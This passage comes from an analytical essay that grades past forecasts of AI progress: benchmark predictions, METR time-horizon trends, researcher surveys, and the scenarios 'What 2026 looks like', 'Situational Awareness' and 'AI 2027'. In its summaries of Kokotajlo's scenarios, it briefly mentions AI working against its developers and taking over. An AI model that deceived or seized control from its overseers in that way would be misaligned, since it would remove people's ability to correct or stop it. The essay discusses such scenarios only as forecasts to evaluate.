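The Ford Model T followed Wright's law quite well, as McNerney and colleagues mention. Its price fell from $850 in 1908 to under $300 by the mid-1920s. By then, buyers were turning to General Motors' more comfortable closed cars. Ford stopped making the Model T in 1927 and shut its main factory for months to prepare for a new model. Someone extending the curve in 1923 would have forecast an even cheaper Model T, but not the coming fall in demand.

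## Numerical forecasts of AI progress

Cost forecasters can extrapolate from decades of recorded prices. For most of the history of AI, people predicting human-level machines had no such record and relied on judgement. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI or something close to it. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year, using the midpoint where a forecaster gave a range.

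The predicted dates varied widely. Experts often differed by fifty years, in which case at least one of them must be wrong by 25 years or more. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, which was the answer in 21 of the 62 predictions classed as expert and 13 of the other 33. The fifteen predictions that had already failed clustered in much the same way. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. The theory fit the data poorly, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

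Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts' predicted dates look just like those of non-experts, rests on a faulty comparison. In 2016 AI Impacts pointed out that the spreadsheet column used to identify the experts recorded how each person had arrived at a date, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The wide spread of predicted dates doesn't depend on that column.

Armstrong and Sotala argued that predicting when human-level AI will arrive is a bad task for experts. People develop good judgement when a task repeats and they quickly learn whether they were right, but nobody had ever seen human-level AI arrive. Armstrong and Sotala also separated progress by "grind", meaning a lot of steady work, from progress by insight. Grind is fairly predictable. Their example of an insight that nobody could date was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. (The proof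 came in November 2026, with the help of AI.) Many forecasters had argued that AI would arrive once computers matched the brain's speed, which treats the problem as entirely grind, and few of them had explained why no new ideas would be necessary.

### The benchmark forecasts of 2021

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, so a forecast of next year's best score can be checked within a year. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks as of June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes.

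| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (school contest problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% | Far too low |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | 68% | Too low |
| Something Something v2 (understanding video) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher | Slightly too low |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (pictures altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower | Slightly too high |

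The forecasters gave probabilities as well as single numbers. The video and picture results fell inside the range they considered plausible, but the MATH and MMLU results were far outside it. The best MATH score in 2021 was 6.9%, and the forecasters didn't expect it to pass 50% until 2025.

The size of the MATH error depended on timing, because Google published the record-breaking result on the day the question closed. If Google had published it a day later, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast would have been too high. A single yearly reading is therefore a noisy test, but the forecasters were still underestimating progress. By June 2023 the best score was 69.6%, already well above their forecast for 2025.

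The choice of forecasters and the platform's limit on how much uncertainty they could express don't seem to fully explain the error. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, to predict the 2026 MATH score without any such limit. The score reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast, so they had given only about a one in four chance that the 2026 score would be higher.

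Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, reasoning from a list of likely improvements such as larger models and better prompts. Both results fell near the middle of his forecasts, with MATH at the 41st percentile and MMLU at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH this time but again forecast far too low a score on MMLU. Quick feedback evidently helped some people, though two questions are too few to tell how much.

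### The tournament of 2022

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people, some superforecasters and some specialists in fields such as AI and climate, forecast threats to humanity. Of the 172 questions, 38 had answers by 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome of each of the four AI questions it discusses.

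| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| An AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Where the forecasts were wrong, they predicted too little progress. The Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school mathematicians, surprised both groups most. The experts thought an AI gold by 2025 was nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters did, but both groups thought it very unlikely. The same few language models produced the results on all four questions, so the results are closer to one surprise than to four separate ones.

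The experts look better here, but they may have been partly lucky in their field rather than helped by knowing about AI. Experts in both AI and climate technology expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

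Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat members of the public. Neither group beat two simple baselines, one assuming no change and the other extending past trends. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but it still did not beat trend extension. The baselines benefited from questions about slow-moving quantities and unlikely events that didn't happen, so they may not have done well on the AI questions.

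Later forecasts of benchmark scores were more accurate. In a survey that the research group Epoch AI helped analyse, people predicted AI progress during 2025. The median forecasts were close to the outcomes on most benchmarks, but about 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. The forecasters' better results don't necessarily show more skill, because they had already seen several years of rapid gains and were predicting only one year ahead, compared with two or three in the tournament.

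### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts has surveyed a much larger group, researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In 2016, 352 of them estimated when AI would first be able to do particular tasks. Their median dates included 2024 for translating languages, 2026 for writing a good high-school essay, 2027 for driving a truck and 2049 for writing a bestseller.

The essay forecast was about three years too late, since language models could write passable school essays by 2023. The translation forecast was roughly right. The researchers were too optimistic about laundry, expecting a robot to fold clothes as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, when no robot was close. Software again progressed faster than the automation of physical work, much as it had with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019.

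The more distant dates depend heavily on the wording of the question. In 2016 the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, but the same chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation only within about 120 years. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should not be so much later. The gap remained in 2023, when the 2,778 researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation.

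The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one from the 2022 survey, and ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. A forecast that moves that far in about a year reflects how researchers currently feel as much as it measures anything, although they were right to notice that language models had improved faster than they expected.

Forecasts about mathematics show the same uncertainty. *2025 in AI predictions* records a forecaster who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize, during 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that the median member of a large expert panel gave the same 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The individual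 forecaster was too early by less than a year. The event fell well within the panel's window, so the panel's forecast wasn't wrong, but a 40% chance that it wouldn't happen by 2040 now looks very cautious.

### The length of tasks that AI can do

Models quickly reach the top of most benchmarks, which makes it hard to track progress for long. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, created a measure that it hoped would last longer. A model's *50% time horizon* is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. The model itself usually takes much less time.

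Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks. In the shortest, a person picks out a type of file in three seconds or less, and one of the longer ones is to make a trading program run thirty times faster, which takes eight hours. They collected over 800 timed attempts by people and had each model try each task about eight times. They then fitted a curve to each model's results:

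$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(\ln h \,-\, \ln t)}}$$

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Models' 80% horizons, the task lengths at which they succeeded 80% of the time, were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon a fifth as long, or 24 minutes. Then *β* is about 0.86, and the model would complete about 23% of eight-hour tasks.

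The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. Over that period it doubled every 207 days, with a plausible range of 166 to 240. By extending this trend, Kwa and colleagues forecast that models would reach a horizon of one month of human work, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The date isn't very sensitive to measurement errors. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, models would reach one month a little under two years later.

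The forecast is not due yet, but newer models allow an early check. The table starts from METR's later estimate of o3's time horizon, two hours, and doubles it every 207 days.

| Model | Expected horizon | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2.9 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.2 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 5.4 hours | About 12 hours |
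| GPT-6 Astra (reported in November 2026) | 14 hours | About 40 hours |

The estimates for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 come from METR's (2026) January revision, and the one for Opus 4.6 comes from the newsletter Understanding AI, which quotes METR. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week. If the report is right, progress has been roughly ten months ahead of the 2025 trend. From there, even at the old doubling time, the horizon would reach a month by early 2028, just before the range Kwa and colleagues forecast.

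They had warned that the trend might be speeding up, and o3 was already above the long-run line. In the January revision, the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The 131-day rate implied about 10 hours for Opus 4.6 and 44 hours for the latest models, close to the measured values. The 89-day rate fitted the most recent data, but it was based on fewer models over a shorter period. It implied well over a hundred hours by November, so a forecaster who used it would have been further off than one who used the 131-day rate.

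Forecasts that departed from the trend also erred in both directions. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt recalled having seen reasonably good arguments that time horizons would jump to eight hours by then. He found that progress had been faster than in the past but had involved no such jump (Greenblatt, 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*). In January 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence forecast time horizons for the end of the year, and by early March the number already seemed clearly too low (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

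### How much the trend measures

The individual estimates are much less certain than they appear in the table. METR's range for Opus 4.5 runs from under three hours to more than twelve. In March, METR (2026) reported that other reasonable curve fits would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Such errors mostly affect all models together, so they affect the slope less than they affect any single estimate.

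Long tasks are the weakest part of the data. The revised set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. By May 2026 METR was warning, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November estimate of a working week comes from a newer set with longer tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, so the table compares measurements based on somewhat different sets of tasks.

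The horizon may also grow faster at some lengths than at others for reasons unrelated to the pace of research. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. GPT-4's horizon was about three and a half minutes, so its successors passed through this easier range in 2023 and 2024, which made progress look faster than it was. This can't explain the growth since then, because the later models all had horizons above 30 minutes.

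A month of work is also ambiguous. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some of METR's programming jobs, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The time horizon is based on people who, like the contractors, start without knowing the project, so a task that takes them a month might take an experienced member of the team one to four days. METR's tasks are mostly in software, where a program can check the answer. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, and a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

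The November update included work that is harder to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The trend has held for seven years on well-defined software tasks, so it is a good basis for forecasting how AI will do on them. Extending it to research or management requires a separate argument that skill at checkable tasks will carry over.

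### Rodney Brooks's sceptical forecasts

Most of the forecasts so far were too cautious about software. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who taught at MIT and co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, was cautious on purpose because he thought the press was exaggerating AI. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to grade them every New Year until 2050. In Brooks (2019), "NET 2030" means no earlier than 2030, "BY 2030" means by then, and "NIML" means not in his lifetime, which he took to be after 2049. He marks a prediction green if it was right, red if he was too pessimistic and blue if he was too optimistic.

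After the first year, he had five correct predictions and no wrong ones. Two were that academics and the technical press would discuss the limits of deep learning, the method behind modern AI, though he had noted in the original list that academics were already doing so. Another was that no American rocket would carry people into orbit during 2018.

Only 6 of his 32 predictions about cars and AI say that something will happen by a given date. Nearly all the others say only that something won't happen before a certain year. A sceptic can be right about these for decades because nothing changes, much as Caplan won bets by betting against extreme positions. Such predictions are informative when many other people expected the event sooner, or when the event happens early and the sceptic has to mark the prediction wrong.

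Enough time has passed to compare several of his predictions with events:

| Prediction in 2018 | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis that go anywhere within part of a major US city: NET 2032 | Waymo has sold such rides in San Francisco since 2023 | About nine years too pessimistic |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales: NET 2027 | The share is still well below that in late 2026 | None |
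| Laboratory demonstration of a conversational agent that keeps long-term context and avoids obvious patterns: NET 2023 | OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 | Close, depending on the standard |
| Two different companies carry people into orbit on US rockets: BY 2022 | SpaceX did in 2020, Boeing in 2024 | Two years too optimistic |

Brooks could dispute the taxi result because he required that nobody drive the car remotely, and Waymo's staff can advise a car that gets stuck, although its software does the driving. On a normal reading, his forecast is a clear miss in the area where his caution had seemed most justified. Many companies had promised driverless taxis by 2020 or so, and he was right that they would be late, but he overestimated the delay.

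His prediction about the future of AI research is harder to score. He expected a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning to appear between 2023 and 2027, and said that somebody must already have published papers on it. Large language models became the next big thing on schedule, and researchers had published the design they use in 2017, but these models are a form of deep learning. A grader could give the prediction full marks for its timing, or count it among his largest errors because he argued that deep learning was close to its limits.

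Brooks's list has no predictions about AI writing software or proving theorems. When a reader asked why it left out video games, where DeepMind's programs had begun to beat professionals, Brooks answered that such results meant nothing for the progress of AI. His predictions about robots may turn out very well. He expected no generally available dexterous robot hand before 2030 and no robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048. Because the list consists mostly of things he expected to be slow, his caution would look good even if he had misjudged the field as a whole.

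### Current dates from experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute asks a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters for new forecasts every month. In the round held between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked how long METR's 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The best model's horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Nearly all the progress that the median forecasters expected by the end of the year had therefore happened before the survey closed.

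The panel was also cautious about when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. Experts expected this in 2030 and superforecasters in 2028. Extrapolating from 1.5 hours in April 2026 gives September 2027 at METR's original doubling time and early 2027 at the faster rate since 2023. The panel's forecasts therefore implied a slowdown, though its members may have had good reasons to expect one. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon really is a working week, and the usual ratio between the two horizons holds, its 80% horizon is already between seven and ten hours.

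The panel counted a system as artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it was on sale to the public and outperformed a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The forecasts were of when, if ever, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

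News reports tend to omit that the experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes AGI arrives this century. If there is a 20% chance that it doesn't, the chance of AGI by 2050 falls to about 40% and reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. That is nearly thirty years after Kurzweil's date of 2029, though his definition of AGI has varied and the experts' definition includes a cost limit and a vote.

The same experts gave AI an average 35% chance of mattering at least as much as agriculture by 2040. By the same calculation, they gave only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Part of the mismatch may come from comparing averages with medians. Many experts may also think AI could transform society without first meeting the panel's definition of AGI. If so, 2050 is the wrong date to quote for when they expect the transformation.

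## Narrative forecasts of AI progress

Some writers on AI have forecast its progress as a connected story in which each phase brings about the next, much as Toffler and Kurzweil did, whereas surveys and benchmark forecasts cover one question at a time. These writers attach dates and numbers to many of the phases, so graders could start checking the forecasts within a few years.

### Kokotajlo's scenario of 2021

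In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, published *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), an imagined history of AI up to 2026. He wrote a history of 2022, took it as given when writing 2023, and continued year by year. He expected the real world to diverge quickly from his account.

In Kokotajlo's story, companies train large models on images as well as text and tune them to hold conversations. The chatbots earn enough to pay for their training. Around 2024 companies stop making models much bigger and get more out of them by letting them run longer, write notes to themselves and pass work to one another. He called these arrangements "bureaucracies", and most people now call them agents. Training on the strategy game Diplomacy teaches the models to pursue goals, and by 2026 they are useful assistants. Governments, companies and political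 campaigns use the same technology for propaganda and censorship, until the internet splits into rival political territories.

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, Spicer graded the claims for 2022 to 2024 on Arb's scale. He spent about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition.

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
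| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

That is a hit rate of 73% by Karnofsky's rule, which ignores the middle column. Asimov's was 44%, but he was forecasting 30 years or more ahead, while Kokotajlo was forecasting at most three. Kokotajlo's results get worse with each year of the scenario. Subject matter may explain some of the decline, because the 2024 section has much more about politics and society, where Spicer thought the scenario was weaker. Spicer also changed several marks after showing them to Eli Lifland, who published another scenario with Kokotajlo less than two months later.

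In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) reviewed the scenario with Kokotajlo. They counted the revenue, the shift to agents and the arrival of assistants in 2026 as successes. Kokotajlo conceded that he had been too optimistic about how fast companies could build chip factories, and that he had "basically missed" on propaganda. He was also wrong about games. Companies trained their agents on mathematics, coding and web research, and Meta's Diplomacy program appeared in 2022, three years earlier than he had predicted.

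The two gradings disagree about the prediction that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models. Spicer considered it among the most impressive predictions, but Collier said companies had trained some bigger models that year, and Kokotajlo agreed. Kokotajlo may have been too hard on himself when he cited his claim that AI wouldn't speed up economic growth by 2026 as a sign that he had underestimated AI's spread. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found no large effect on output or employment by October, so the claim looks right.

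Kokotajlo never finished the chapter for 2027. He explained in a later note that AI takes over that year in his draft, and that he had found writing about a takeover difficult and confusing. The favorable assessments of his forecast therefore cover only the published part, which stops before the takeover. He suspected that many readers who thought that part sounded about right had not noticed where it was heading.

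### *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay of about 165 pages, in June 2024. He measured progress in orders of magnitude of "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. Companies were using about three times as much computing power for their largest models each year, and better algorithms added about another factor of three. At those rates, effective compute would grow about tenfold each year, or ten-thousandfold between 2023 and 2027. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", which means removing obstacles to using a model's existing abilities, for example by letting it reason at length or operate a computer.

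From these trends he inferred that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Companies would then run millions of automated researchers and might make a decade of progress in a year. In the rest of his scenario, the United States government realises what is at stake, takes charge of the work and races China to superintelligence.

Several people have graded the essay, none of them with a panel of independent judges:

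- Delisle (2025), in *Situational Awareness: A One-Year Retrospective*, compared the estimates of computing power and algorithmic progress with public data and found that they mostly checked out. He called the work inherently noisy.
- Harris (2026), in *How did Leopold do?*, had Anthropic's Claude check the main claims against evidence from the web, and had Google's Gemini challenge the results twice.
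- Dubach (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner: Situational Awareness Two Years On*, counted eight predictions about technology and infrastructure as confirmed and eight about political economy as false.
- Edison (2026), in *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, rated three major predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. Edison used AI to write part of the scorecard.

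Dubach's split looks too neat, since one of the eight confirmations is itself a forecast, the chip company AMD's estimate that the market for AI computing will reach a trillion dollars. Still, Edison's one clear miss fits the same pattern. Aschenbrenner expected open models, which anyone can download and run, to fall behind as the leading companies kept their methods secret, but in late 2026 the best open models are Chinese and only some months behind.

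His revenue forecast was a plain extrapolation. OpenAI's revenue had been doubling about every six months, and he calculated that at this pace a single company would reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue by the middle of 2026. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached that rate by July, and Anthropic alone was at about $65 billion in September. The forecast was too high for one company, but by less than a factor of two after two years of very fast growth.

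The deadlines for his largest claims haven't passed. He expected the automated researcher by the end of 2027 and the government project in 2027 or 2028. Private companies still run the leading American efforts.

### *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues used Kokotajlo's 2021 method again. The scenario follows an invented company, OpenBrain, whose agents help it do AI research. Faster research produces better agents, which speed up research again. OpenBrain automates all its coding early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. China steals a model along the way. After finding signs that their AI is working against them, OpenBrain's managers must decide whether to slow down. AI takes over in the ending where they continue, and people keep control in the one where they slow down.

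In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, estimated how fast each quantity in the numerical claims moved compared with the scenario, but gave no hit rate. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. That figure is an average across categories, used because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. A simple average of the 15 would have been 75%.

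The accuracy of the individual forecasts varied. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, rather than in June as forecast. Its annualised revenue was about $20 billion by the end of the year, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion.

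The scenario was published 21 months before the start of 2027 and 33 months before the end of that year. To adjust for a pace of 65%, we can divide both by 0.65, which gives 32 and 51 months and moves the events of 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. This conversion only makes sense if the real world is following the same path more slowly, so it doesn't apply to events that never happen.

The graders judged most of the descriptive claims to be on schedule, and an outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found the mid-2025 claims about a month late. But these were the easiest claims in the scenario to get right, and AI Futures Project admits that some passages described what was already true at publication. It also found that the top American company was at most two months ahead of its rivals, instead of the three to nine months in the scenario.

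Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) added a note in July that the pace now looked more like 75%, and in August the group put it at 70% to 90%. The estimate then changed sharply for the quantity that matters most to the scenario, how much AI speeds up AI research. METR had unusually close access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) summarise METR's finding as Anthropic making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI accounting for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They convert this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone (about 2^0.8) and conclude that the real world is five months ahead of the scenario.

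The 1.7 can't be compared directly with the scenario's figure of 1.9 for the end of 2026, because the 1.9 covers only software research, while the 1.7 covers all AI progress, including progress from using more chips. If software research and chips each contributed half of normal progress, for example, software research would have to run 2.4 times as fast as normal to raise the total to 1.7, which is more than the scenario's 1.9.

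This is the best evidence so far for the mechanism in *AI 2027*, but it is shaky. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. In February the scenario's authors had rated this same quantity behind schedule, largely because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. The change from that grade to five months ahead of schedule, in only nine months, shows how hard the speed-up is to measure.

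According to AI Futures Project, the model behind the scenario's dates also implied that by the end of 2026 AI would complete tasks of about 120 hours, or three working weeks, with 80% reliability. METR's measurements suggest roughly seven to ten hours, at least for models the public can use. If these measurements and those of research speed are both roughly right, AI is speeding up research, but the tasks it can reliably finish are still much shorter than the model implied.

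The AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed a great deal. The group pushed back its expected dates during 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) then brought Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put his median at November 2027 and Lifland's at January 2030, though both used the same model. After METR's report, everyone in the group forecast that AI would probably overtake the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November below 4%.

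### Trend claims and story claims

The writers seldom said which claims came from extending a trend, so any sorting is approximate. This table covers selected claims due by the end of 2026.

| Claim | Scenario | Basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest training run of 2024 uses about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 2021 | Measured trend | About right |
| One company earns $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026 | *Situational Awareness* | Measured trend | Too high by less than a factor of two |
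| The leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | *AI 2027* | Measured trend | Too low; about $65 billion |
| AI reliably completes three-week tasks by the end of 2026 | *AI 2027* | Measured trend, assumed to accelerate | Too high by more than a factor of ten |
| Companies let models run longer instead of making them bigger | 2021 | Technical reasoning | Mostly right |
| AI assistants do serious work in 2026 | 2021 | Technical reasoning | Right |
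| The internet splits into separate political territories | 2021 | Social story | Wrong |
| Open models fall behind | *Situational Awareness* | Social story | Wrong |
| China merges its leading AI projects in mid-2026 | *AI 2027* | Social story | No sign of it |

The trend claims missed in both directions, but the quantities did grow very quickly, as predicted. The least accurate of these was the task-length forecast, the one that assumed the trend would speed up. Most of the social claims failed outright.

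The technical claims were the most accurate, and they could not have come from extrapolating a trend. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had looked at the technology of 2021 and asked what the obvious next step was. Models that predict text could become models that write it, then models that use their own writing to work through a problem, then agents. He added that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. His reasoning resembles that in the Microsoft memos Luu admired, where one development leads to another for reasons a reader can check.

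Kokotajlo also drew on existing trends for his social claims, describing the growth of propaganda and censorship as an extension of what had been going on for years. But he judged these trends by impression. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to be moderating content from a left-wing perspective, and he expected this to continue and provoke a reaction. Several of the companies later became more neutral or changed sides. With only an impression of a political trend, a forecaster has no growth rate to extrapolate and no past errors from which to estimate how wrong the forecast could be.

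The scenario writers also benefited from the period, because they expected fast progress and got it. They would look good next to more cautious forecasters even if they had no special skill. Todd notes that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that figure by July. *AI 2027* was also too low, despite being written as an aggressive scenario. A slowdown would better test whether these writers can tell when a boom will last.

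### *AI as Normal Technology*

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) offer the best-known alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they do expect large effects. They present the claim that AI is normal technology as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and a prescription for how people should treat it.

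Narayanan and Kapoor also describe progress in stages, but they think every technology goes through the same ones. First researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Then companies turn it into products, such as a code editor that uses AI. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* divide what follows into early adoption, as when individuals build simple apps with AI, and adaptation, as when software becomes extremely personalised. The stages move at different speeds. A laboratory can improve a method in months, but a hospital has to satisfy regulators, retrain staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. In areas where errors have serious consequences, Narayanan and Kapoor expect use to lag decades behind what the technology can do. They also think benchmarks predict economic effects poorly, because benchmarks measure progress in methods, not the usefulness of products.

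Very little of this can be graded yet. A forecast that something will take decades can't be confirmed before the 2040s, though it could be proved wrong sooner. The lack of a visible effect on economic growth in 2026 fits the theory, but Kokotajlo also predicted this in his 2021 scenario, so it doesn't favour either side. Adoption figures don't settle much either. Todd reports that most members of a forecasting panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and that the actual figure was 5.7%. Adoption was faster than the panel expected but still covered a small share of work, and the theory gives no figure to compare it with.

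METR's finding bears on Narayanan and Kapoor's theory less directly than it seems to, because it concerns the speed of invention. An AI company can use its own tools as soon as they work, without asking a regulator. The theory's main claim is about how quickly everyone else adopts AI. That claim would look doubtful if hospitals, courts and banks started handing over important decisions to AI within a few years of each new model.

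The essay does predict, more specifically, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A good experiment could refute either prediction, but no result could ever confirm them because neither has a date.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* opposes Narayanan and Kapoor's view, arguing that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. But it grants that they are probably closer to right about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. That question at least specifies a year. Grading their theory sooner would require more specific claims, such as a ceiling on the share of working hours that involve AI in 2030.

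### The price of detail

The general objection to scenarios is that every added detail gives the story another way to be wrong. Suppose a story has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

or 33%, although every step is likely. With ten such steps it is 11%.

Readers tend to find a detailed forecast more likely, because details make a story easier to imagine. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations was. The second group gave a higher probability, even though an invasion was only one of the ways relations could break down.

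The arithmetic depends on what the 80% means. If each of the five steps has an 80% chance taken separately, and all depend on the same thing, such as continued fast progress in AI, they may happen or fail together, and the chance of all five could be as high as 80%. Scenario writers can fairly argue that their steps support one another, but then one wrong assumption can make all of them fail, as with Kahn and Wiener's innovations.

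Writing a story one step at a time also tends to make its dates too early, because a step can run late by more than it can run early. Suppose each of five steps has a 60% chance of taking 6 months and a 40% chance of taking 18. A writer who always picks the likelier length gets a total of 30 months, but the chance that all five steps are that quick is only 8%. The most likely result is that two are slow, for a total of 54 months. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

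Kokotajlo accepts the main objection, telling Collier that a full story is "way less likely to be true" than a few specific claims and that scenarios should complement ordinary forecasting. But he argues that writing one shows how developments interact. A writer who has to fill in every year may find that an outcome that sounded absurd follows from reasonable steps, or that one that sounded reasonable has a flaw. He says, for example, that he thought to ask what chatbots would say about their own feelings only when he reached that point in the story. He was partly right in expecting companies to begin with flat denials and then move to more interesting answers, as some did.

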